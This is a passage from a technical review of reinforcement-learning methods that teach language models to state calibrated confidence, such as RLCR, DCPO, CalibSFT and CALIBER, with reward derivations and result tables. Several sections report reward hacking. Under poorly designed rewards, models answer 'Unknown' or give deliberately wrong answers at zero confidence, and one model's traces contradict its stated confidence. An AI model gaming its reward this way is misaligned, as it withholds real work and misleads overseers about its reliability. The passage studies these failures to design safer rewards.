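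One question was about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the researchers had removed the paragraphs containing the answer. The trained model reasoned from his appearances in French and Italian films and answered "French". It wrote in its analysis that no paragraph gave his nationality, and it stated a confidence of 0.4. A version trained with ordinary RLVR answered "American" and expressed no doubt in its reasoning.

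The RLCR reward is

reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². The reference answer for Sernas was "Lithuanian-born French", so a program that requires an exact match would mark "French" wrong. At a confidence of 0.4 it would earn −0.16, and at full confidence it would earn −1.

During training, the model writes 32 attempts at each question. A program extracts the answer and confidence from each attempt and uses them to calculate the reward. The model also earns a reward for using the tags properly. As in RLVR, training then favours the attempts with above-average rewards. Here is how that would work with four attempts, leaving out the reward for the tags.

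| Answer | Confidence | RLVR reward | RLCR reward | RLCR reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | +0.77 |
| Right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.53 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.26 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0 | −0.81 | −1.03 |

RLCR discourages the confident wrong answer about four times as strongly as the other wrong answer, while RLVR would discourage both equally. The usual training algorithm, GRPO, would also divide the last column by the standard deviation of the rewards. Damani and colleagues leave out that step because they think doing so may help the model learn from extreme miscalibration.

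### Why a likelier answer always earns more

Since RLCR combines two goals, one might worry that a model would give up accuracy to improve its calibration. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward gives it no reason to. If an answer is right with probability *p*, its expected reward is

*p* × (1 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

For any answer, the best confidence to state is *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². An answer that is 30% likely to be right earns 0.09 on average, and one that is 80% likely earns 0.64. A deliberately wrong answer earns at most 0. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability.

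RLCR discourages confident guesses, but it doesn't teach a model to say "I don't know". On average, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns −0.80 if the model states 100% confidence and 0.01 if it states 10%. "I don't know" earns at most 0 if the marking program counts it as wrong, so the guess at 10% confidence still earns slightly more. Under RLVR, the same guess earns 0.10 on average at any stated confidence.

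RLCR also rewards progress on hard questions less than RLVR does. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under RLVR but only 0.03 under RLCR. Going from 80% to 90% adds 0.10 under RLVR and 0.17 under RLCR. The proof shows which behaviour gets the highest expected reward, but not how quickly training will produce it.

### How the log score can reward wrong answers

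Replacing the squared gap with the log score breaks the guarantee. A right answer then earns 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one earns ln(1 − *q*). The best confidence is still *p*, but the expected reward becomes

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is negative whenever *p* is below about 0.65.

| Chance of being right | Expected reward, squared gap | Expected reward, log score |
|---|---|---|
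| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Deliberately wrong, stated at 0% | 0 | 0 |

With the log score, a model that has a 60% chance of answering correctly does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

The log score fails because its penalty can outweigh the reward for being right. Damani and colleagues show that a proper scoring rule is safe if, at every confidence level *q*, the penalty for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by no more than the correctness reward. With the squared gap, the difference is 1 − 2*q*, which is never more than 1. With the log score, the difference grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

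They tested this on a toy task. The model saw between zero and five random draws from five options, whose probabilities it didn't know, and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong, and state a confidence of 0. After training on 10,000 examples with the squared gap, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log score, it answered "−1" almost every time, which gave it a perfect ECE of 0 but an accuracy of 0%.

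Damani and colleagues designed the task to leave the model very uncertain, and they told it about the "−1" option. When they trained a model with the log score on real questions, it didn't collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its ECE was 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the model trained with the squared gap. They suggest that the danger depends on the questions and the size of the model.

### What RLCR did for accuracy and calibration

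The real questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer combines facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. Damani and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of these questions. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on 1,000 questions with both paragraphs present and on six other question sets of kinds the training data did not cover (out-of-distribution).

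The strongest competing method adds a classifier, which is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right.

| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
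| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's confidence on HotpotQA far better calibrated, with little or no loss of accuracy. The 0.9-point difference in accuracy from RLVR is well within the margin of error, which is about 3 points for each figure. The RLCR model's Brier score was 0.21, better than the roughly 0.24 it would have got by stating its average accuracy every time. It used the whole confidence scale, whereas nearly all the RLVR model's confidences were between 0.9 and 1.

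The comparison with RLVR somewhat favors RLCR, because the RLVR model never had to state its confidence during training. The researchers obtained its confidence afterwards by adding a request for a number to the end of its output. The classifier is a stronger baseline and came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, but it needs a second large model.

The mathematics results were less favourable to RLCR. Damani and colleagues trained versions of the same starting model on 15,000 problems with numerical answers and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems and five other sets.

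| Version | Mathematics accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on five other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| RLVR with a classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after a supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

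RLCR and the classifier had the same ECE on mathematics, but the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones much better, as measured by AUROC. The RLCR model's analyses were also generic and seldom referred to particular steps. To improve them, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write analyses of 500 of the starting model's solutions and trained the model to imitate these before RLCR. This supervised warm-up raised the AUROC to the classifier's level, but accuracy on the other sets fell to 43.8%, below the starting model's accuracy.

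Most of this loss in accuracy came from a formatting habit the model learned in mathematics training, though it first looked like forgotten knowledge. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model often identified the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number between the answer tags. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%. With the new prompt, ECE on the other sets rose from 0.18 to 0.21.

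Damani and colleagues also trained two other models on HotpotQA. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 and RLVR had 0.38. The gap was smaller with Qwen3-8B, where RLCR had an ECE of 0.23 and RLVR had 0.36. For both models, accuracy was about the same under the two methods.

### Calibration on other kinds of question

The average ECE of 0.21 for the HotpotQA-trained model combines errors in opposite directions.

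| Question set | RLCR accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

On CommonsenseQA, the RLCR model got 91% of the answers right, so its average confidence can't have been more than 9 points too high, and its ECE of 0.30 must come mainly from underconfidence. On SimpleQA, it got only 12% right and must have been overconfident. If nearly all the calibration error on each set was in one direction, the model's average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA, a difference of only about 15 points compared with 79 points for accuracy.

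The model seems to have learned a level of confidence that suits questions of HotpotQA's difficulty and adjusted it too little elsewhere. Its calibration was best on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was almost the same as on HotpotQA. With only six sets, this pattern could have other explanations, but it is a reason to retest a model's calibration on much easier or harder questions.

The RLVR model had a low ECE on CommonsenseQA only because it gave almost full confidence to every answer and happened to be right 91% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence didn't help identify its errors. The RLCR model's AUROC was 0.73, which would make it the better choice for someone deciding which answers to check, despite its higher ECE.

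### Does the reward or the written analysis do the work?

RLCR changes both the reward and what the model writes. To separate the effects of these changes, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its analysis and asked the RLVR model to write one.

| Version | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on six other sets | Average length on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 tokens |
| RLCR without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 tokens |
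| RLVR with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 tokens |
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 tokens |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the RLVR model for an analysis barely helped on HotpotQA, while the RLCR model stayed fairly well calibrated without one and wrote less than half as much. The RLCR model had still practised writing analyses during training, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do without that practice. In the toy task, however, the squared-gap reward produced an ECE of 0.02 without any written analysis.

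The analyses contain information that helps predict whether an answer is right. The researchers trained classifiers to make this prediction from either the RLVR model's output or the RLCR model's output with the confidence removed. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters did better with the RLCR output, but those with 7 billion did about equally well with either. A large enough model can apparently find the same reasons for doubt in the solution itself.

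### Training the confidence but not the answer

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to fix the answer before rewarding the confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model writes an answer and then, in a separate step, gives a confidence from 0 to 10. Only the confidence earns a reward, so the model can't gain by changing its answer, which makes the log score safe to use.

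Because the log of zero is undefined, a confidence of 10 is scored as 99.9% and a confidence of 0 as 0.1%. The penalty for a wrong answer at 10 is still so large that stating 10 earns a higher expected reward than stating 9 only if the answer is at least 98% likely to be right. With the squared gap, the cutoff would be about 95%.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, which is not a reasoning model, on TriviaQA. Training lowered its ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe of the model's internal activity had about the same ECE as the trained model and an AUROC of 0.82. Agreement among ten sampled answers also had an AUROC of 0.82, but its ECE was 0.11. The trained model's stated confidence was therefore at least as informative as the probe's estimate.

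The method reduced ECE less in some other models. ECE started between 0.32 and 0.53 and fell to 0.09 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B. The probe had a lower ECE for all three. The improvement transferred unevenly to new subjects. On medical exam questions, the trivia-trained Llama model had an ECE of 0.11, compared with 0.45 without the training. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE was 0.29, no better than the untrained model's 0.28, though its AUROC was higher (0.64 against 0.54).

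Damani and colleagues tried two versions of calibration-only training on their RLVR model, both using the squared gap. When the reward applied to the whole output, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to 0%. When the reward applied only to the analysis and confidence, accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. But the AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR, so the stated confidence hardly helped to identify errors. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLVR may make calibration harder to learn afterwards, or that accuracy and calibration may be easier to learn together. *Rewarding Doubt* shows that separate training can produce good discrimination, at least for a model that answers trivia without reasoning.

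### Separate rewards for right and wrong answers

RLCR is one of many rewards that encourage both accuracy and honest confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe the whole family. A right answer with confidence *q* earns *f*(*q*), and a wrong one earns *g*(*q*). The reward has to meet two conditions:

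*f*′(*q*) / (1 − *q*) = −*g*′(*q*) / *q* ≥ 0 for every *q* between 0 and 1

*f*(0) ≥ *g*(0)

Under the first condition, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. Raising confidence slightly increases the reward if the answer is right and reduces it if the answer is wrong, and the condition makes the expected gain and loss cancel when *q* equals *p*. If the ratio is strictly positive, any other confidence gives a lower expected reward. The second condition ensures that a right answer always earns at least as much reward as a wrong one with the same confidence, so a model can't gain by lowering its chance of being right. RLCR meets both conditions, since *f*(0) and *g*(0) are both 0.

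Doubling RLCR's calibration penalty breaks the second condition, because *f*(0) falls to −1. The expected reward for an honest attempt becomes 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below one half, so the model does better by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and found it in ordinary datasets. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training with four rewards. The middle columns cover a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, and the last covers the easy problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset.

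| Reward | HotpotQA | Paragraphs removed, easy | Paragraphs removed, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 65.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| RLCR with double penalty | 65.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 64.7% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Both unsafe rewards did little harm on ordinary HotpotQA, where the model was usually right. When paragraphs were missing, accuracy fell most in relative terms on the hard questions, which is consistent with the model giving up on those first. On DeepMath, some models gave up completely and ended training by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Partial hacking could be hard to notice if accuracy on easier questions rises enough to offset the loss on hard ones.

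The formulas don't fully predict when this will happen. On the hard problems in another mathematics dataset, the model trained for correctness got 32% right. Adding the log score lowered that only to 27%, although giving up would have earned a higher reward. Damani and colleagues also saw no collapse with the log score when they trained a larger model on a similar version of HotpotQA.

Giving the log score less weight can make it safe. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19 and set a minimum confidence of about 0.5%, so that giving up never increased the reward. Accuracy on all four datasets was then close to that of training that rewarded only correctness.

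Rewards that meet both conditions can still differ in how they treat overconfidence. One of those tested gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, either mistake lowers it by 0.04. Models trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence more tended to be less overconfident, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many outputs had formatting errors. A developer could use such a reward where overconfidence is the more dangerous mistake, but it may reduce accuracy. The reward above cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, even though it gave the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

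These rewards are closely related to the tests Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and abstaining scores zero. Suppose the model states its confidence *q* before anyone chooses the threshold *t*, and its answer counts only if *q* is above *t*. If every threshold is equally likely, the average score is *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, which is the reward just described. If lower thresholds are more likely, in proportion to 1 − *t*, the average score is exactly the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting both conditions is a weighted combination of such tests, apart from constants added for right and wrong answers.

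Training with a single threshold teaches a model much less about how confident to be. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so it only had to learn whether its chance of being right was above one half. When they later told it to answer every HotpotQA question and state its confidence, its ECE was 0.31, ten times RLCR's.

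## What goes wrong in calibration training, and which repairs work?

RLCR's reward is highest when a model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its true chance of being right, but training may not produce that behaviour. Training can go wrong if a poorly chosen confidence lowers the reward for good reasoning, or if the model rarely states a better confidence for training to reinforce. Researchers have proposed repairs for these problems and two others, but have tested them only in models with 30 billion parameters or fewer.

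### When one reward covers the answer and the confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that improving an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with calibrating it. Their proof assumes that the model tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Under that assumption, making right answers more likely raises the model's average confidence, but calibrating it requires lowering that average.

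The conflict arises because the proof holds accuracy fixed while deriving how to improve calibration. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, with 90% confidence when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 85%, 35 points above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 60%, average confidence rises to 86%, but the gap shrinks to 26 points. RLCR also wouldn't favour the wrong attempts for their lower confidence, because it compares each attempt's confidence with that attempt's own result. The right attempts earn 0.99 and the wrong ones −0.64.

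A stronger reason to separate the two goals is that RLCR gives a single reward to the whole response. If eight attempts are all correct, seven with 90% confidence and one with 50%, the seven each get a reward of 0.99 and the eighth gets 0.75, which is 0.21 below the average of all eight. Training therefore makes the whole eighth response less likely, including its correct reasoning, even though only its stated confidence was off. Such mistakes may average out over many questions, but they make training noisier. RLCR also rewards progress on hard questions less than RLVR does. Limited training can therefore fail to reach an optimum even when one exists.

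Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), scores the two parts of the response separately. The reasoning and answer get the usual reward of 1 or 0, which changes only the probabilities of their tokens. The confidence gets its own reward, which changes only the probabilities of the confidence tokens. In the example, DCPO would leave the eighth attempt's reasoning alone and discourage only its "50%". The two rewards still update the same network, so they can affect each other indirectly.

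DCPO's confidence reward compares the stated number with a target that blends the attempt's own result with the share of attempts at that question that were right. If 70% were right and both parts of the blend have equal weight, the target is 0.85 for a right attempt and 0.35 for a wrong one. Across all attempts, the targets average 0.70, which matches the share that were right. However, DCPO penalizes the absolute gap rather than the squared gap, so it still rewards exaggeration. A model that can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% but only 0.15 if it states 85%.

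Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode switched off, on mathematics problems. These are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR, token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, target is the group's share only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO, target is the attempt's own result only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
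| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO and RLCR had almost the same ECE, so DCPO's main claimed advantage is that it doesn't lose accuracy. But RLCR's overall accuracy was less than a point below the RLVR model's when both had to state their confidence. The largest loss was on AIME 2024, where RLCR got 32.8% right and RLVR 40.0%, a difference of about two problems on a 30-problem test. DCPO separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR on the three tests with separate figures for both, including AIME 2024, where its AUROC was 0.91 against RLCR's 0.82.

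Removing the separate rewards doubled DCPO's ECE, but RLCR also uses a single reward and had an ECE of only 0.139. Separating the rewards therefore seems necessary for DCPO's confidence reward, but not for calibration training in general.

Other teams have compared RLCR with RLVR under their own conditions. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that RLCR was clearly less accurate in one of three models, while Wang and colleagues found that it was slightly more accurate.

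| Tested by | Model | RLVR accuracy | RLCR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| *CALIBER* | 7-billion-parameter model | 78.9% | 78.6% |
| *CALIBER* | 30-billion-parameter model | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 59.5% | 52.1% |

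These figures are all for mathematics. The loss is usually small but was serious for Llama, so a developer should check for it before using RLCR. When Wang and colleagues trained DCPO under the same conditions as RLCR, its accuracy was 64.7%, slightly below RLCR's. Its ECE was lower on mathematics (0.12 against 0.14) and about the same on other subjects (0.32 against 0.31). DCPO's benefits may therefore depend on the training setup too.

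### When the stated number hardly varies

Reinforcement learning can't favour a confidence that the model never states. Reasoning models start out giving nearly all their answers high confidence, and Wang and colleagues show mathematically why this is hard to unlearn. For a model choosing among a fixed list of confidence values, the push towards value *i* is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states that value, uᵢ is the expected reward for stating it, and J is the average reward over all the values the model might state. If the model almost never states a value, the push is tiny however good the value is.

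Training with a Brier penalty can be slow to correct overconfidence if the model rarely states low confidence. Suppose a model's answers are right 30% of the time, but it states 0.9 confidence in 98% of its attempts and 0.3 in the other 2%. The expected penalty is 0.57 for stating 0.9 and 0.21 for stating 0.3, and the model's average is 0.563. The push towards 0.3 is therefore 0.02 × (0.563 − 0.21), or about 0.007. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong. With attempts sampled in groups of eight, about 85% of groups would contain no 0.3s for training to compare with the 0.9s.

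Xi and colleagues tried RLCR-style training on the reasoning model Qwen3-14B in several settings, using trivia questions with 32 attempts at each, and the model's stated confidence barely changed. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. ECE was 0.194 at both the start and the end.

The size of the rewards may be part of the reason. At 92% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.85, a difference of 1.84. If the model is right 75% of the time, lowering its confidence to 75% would add only 0.03 to its average reward. The much larger gap between right and wrong answers could easily mask this gain. Xi and colleagues say that they tuned these runs only lightly, so the failure shows that calibration didn't emerge easily in their setup, but it doesn't rule out RLCR working on this model.

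Wang and colleagues' repair, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use more of the confidence scale. The model writes 50 attempts at each training question. The researchers replace the confidence in each attempt with the midpoint between the share of the 50 that were right and the attempt's own score, which is 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. If 60% were right, each right attempt gets 80% and each wrong one gets 30%, so the average confidence across all 50 is 60%.

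Many questions are so easy or so hard that the model always or never solves them, so 61% of these new confidence values were exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore select equal numbers of responses for each confidence value. The model learns the confidence from all the selected responses but the reasoning only from the correct ones, so it learns to express doubt about its errors without learning to repeat them.

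They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets from other areas, mostly factual questions.

| Version | Mathematics accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on eight other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
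| RLCR alone | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE on the other sets but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model's confidence was closer to its accuracy overall but was a worse guide to which answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning then raised AUROC above its starting level, so CalibSFT is better as preparation for RLCR than as a substitute for it.

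RLCR also improved AUROC on mathematics without CalibSFT, from 0.719 to 0.824, so the lack of variety slows calibration training but doesn't always stop it. But the RLCR model adjusted its confidence too little between tests. Its accuracy on one hard set of mathematics problems was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT also improved ECE and AUROC with four other reinforcement learning methods, including DCPO, whose ECE on the other sets fell from 0.324 to 0.173. CalibSFT changed which confidence scale worked best. With RLCR alone, ECE on the other sets was lower for a model that could say only "low", "medium" or "high" (0.241) than for one that could state any hundredth between 0 and 1 (0.328). After CalibSFT, the finer scale had the lower ECE (0.182 against 0.203), presumably because the model had learned to use it.

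### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

Xi and colleagues used probe-guided self-distillation instead of reinforcement learning. Their trivia probe was far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, but it needs the model's hidden states, which ordinary users can't see. They therefore used the probe to create training data.

The reasoning model writes 20 attempts at each trivia question, and the probe estimates the chance that each one is right. The researchers replace the model's stated confidence with that estimate, both in the trace and in the final answer. In one attempt, the model named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The correct answer was Glasgow. The probe had estimated a 66% chance that York was right, so the researchers changed both confidence figures to 66%. Another model then filters out traces whose wording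 doesn't fit the new number, such as those that say "definitely" beside 35%. Finally, the researchers use supervised training to teach a model to imitate 10,000 of the edited traces. The trained model can be used without the probe.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The last two columns average three other sets of factual questions.

| Version | Trivia accuracy | Trivia ECE | ECE on other facts | AUROC on other facts |
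|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Probe labels, starting from the reasoning model | 72.9% | 0.031 | 0.135 | 0.774 |
| Probe labels, starting from the pretrained model | 74.9% | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Same, with the probe's average for each question | 74.7% | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| Share of right attempts as the label | 75.0% | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |

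The second row is the fairest contrast with the failed reinforcement learning runs, because its training started from the same model. The new confidence labels were essential, since imitating the traces with their original confidence labels left ECE on other facts at 0.522. The small gain in accuracy also appeared without the new labels, so it came from starting with the pretrained model.

Training on the share of right attempts produced a less calibrated model than training on the probe's estimates, even though the share was the more accurate label. With ten attempts per question, it was typically within 0.08 of the model's true accuracy on that question, while the probe's average was off by 0.19. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's estimates are easier to learn because they depend only on information in the network's hidden state. The share of right attempts also reflects differences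 between questions that the hidden state doesn't capture, so a model can only memorize them.

To test this, they mixed the two kinds of label. Combining the probe's ranking of the traces with the other labels' range of values gave an ECE of 0.145 on other facts. The reverse combination gave 0.233. The probe's ranking accounts for most of the benefit, and nearly all of that came from questions the model almost never got right. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, and they tested only one model.

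Changing the numbers in the trace also kept the model's statements consistent. Xi and colleagues trained the same model with ConfTuner, a method that adjusts only the final number. It had a higher AUROC on other facts (0.815) and a slightly higher ECE (0.125). But when its traces mentioned a confidence, the final number differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for self-distillation. In one trace, the ConfTuner model wrote "maybe around 60%" and then gave a final confidence of 20. An overseer reading the traces would find these contradictions hard to interpret.

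Self-distillation can't correct mistakes that the probe also misses. The researchers selected multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer however they ordered the options. The trained model was right on only 6% of these questions, but its average confidence was 69%, compared with 89% for the original model. The researchers claim calibration only for factual and multiple-choice questions with short answers that a program can check.

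### Confidence before and after thinking

*CALIBER* has a model state its confidence twice. Before thinking, the model estimates from the question alone how likely it is to answer correctly, and after writing a trace and an answer, it estimates how likely that particular answer is to be right. The paper argues that these estimates need different training targets.

If five of eight attempts at a question are right, the target for the early confidence is 0.625 in all eight. The target for the later confidence is 1 in the five right attempts and 0 in the three wrong ones. The reward penalizes the squared gap between each confidence and its target, and adds a point for a right answer.

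The case for different targets is stronger for the later confidence. Training the early confidence on each attempt's own result would make the signal noisier, but the model should still state its chance of solving the question. Training the later confidence on the share of attempts that are correct is more harmful, because the model then has no reason to lower its confidence when it notices an error in its trace.

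In the researchers' tests, the early confidence had its own problem with variety, collapsing to a few values and never recovering. All the attempts at a question share one target, so if the model also states similar confidence each time, the rewards for that confidence hardly differ and differences in correctness dominate the total reward. The researchers fixed this by rewarding only the early confidence and the correct format for the first 400 of the 500 training steps in the 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 in the 30-billion one.

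They trained both models on mathematics and compared several methods under the same conditions. None of the methods used separate rewards for different tokens, so the DCPO here is a simplified version that keeps only its blended target. The last column averages results on graduate-level science, trivia and obscure facts.

| Version | Model size | Mathematics accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on three other sets |
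|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 7 billion | 78.9% | 0.502 | 0.211 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 7 billion | 78.6% | 0.753 | 0.092 | 0.29 |
| Simplified DCPO | 7 billion | 78.9% | 0.780 | 0.059 | 0.27 |
| CALIBER | 7 billion | 78.0% | 0.806 | 0.028 | 0.16 |
| RLVR | 30 billion | 83.3% | 0.528 | 0.162 | 0.59 |
| RLCR | 30 billion | 82.6% | 0.807 | 0.029 | 0.24 |
| Simplified DCPO | 30 billion | 81.7% | 0.811 | 0.027 | 0.20 |
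| CALIBER | 30 billion | 81.7% | 0.797 | 0.022 | 0.18 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE at both model sizes, but its lead was small in the larger model. The mathematics figures make all the methods look slightly better than they are, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report. On the other three sets, which are a better test, CALIBER clearly lowered the smaller model's ECE but didn't improve its AUROC, which averaged 0.69 for both CALIBER and RLCR.

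A version that stated its confidence only before thinking shows why AUROC matters here. With the larger model, this version had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, almost as low as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508, which is close to chance. It had apparently learned to state nearly the same confidence every time. On obscure facts, where accuracy was only 5%, its ECE rose to 0.76.

To test the choice of targets, the researchers swapped them, training the early confidence on each attempt's own result and the later one on the group's share. On mathematics, this made ECE slightly better in the smaller model (0.024 against 0.028) but much worse in the larger one (0.087 against 0.022). On the other three sets, CALIBER had lower ECE than the swapped models in all six comparisons. The swapped models were also trained on a different schedule, which rewarded right answers from the beginning, so the targets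 may not explain the whole difference.

Thinking changed the stated confidence only modestly. On the other three sets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points after thinking when the answer was right, and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

### Using doubts about the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and a reward that checks only the answer would encourage it to be confident anyway. Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It starts with the RLCR reward and subtracts

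λ₁(*a* − *r*)² if the answer is right

λ₂*r*² if the answer is wrong

where *a* is confidence in the answer, *r* is confidence in the reasoning, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of each penalty. The model therefore loses reward for being sure of a right answer while doubting the reasoning behind it, or for trusting reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Nobody has to mark the reasoning, but this also means that training never checks whether the reasoning was sound.

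With the added penalties, a model earns the most reward by being underconfident. If both weights are 1 and an answer is 70% likely to be right, the model does best by stating about 58% confidence in the answer and 40% in the reasoning. This can help against overconfidence, but a model that fully learned the reward would understate its chances of being right. Without the penalty for wrong answers, the best confidence to state would again be 70%.

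Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of other questions.

| Model | Version | Mathematics accuracy | Accuracy on six other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |
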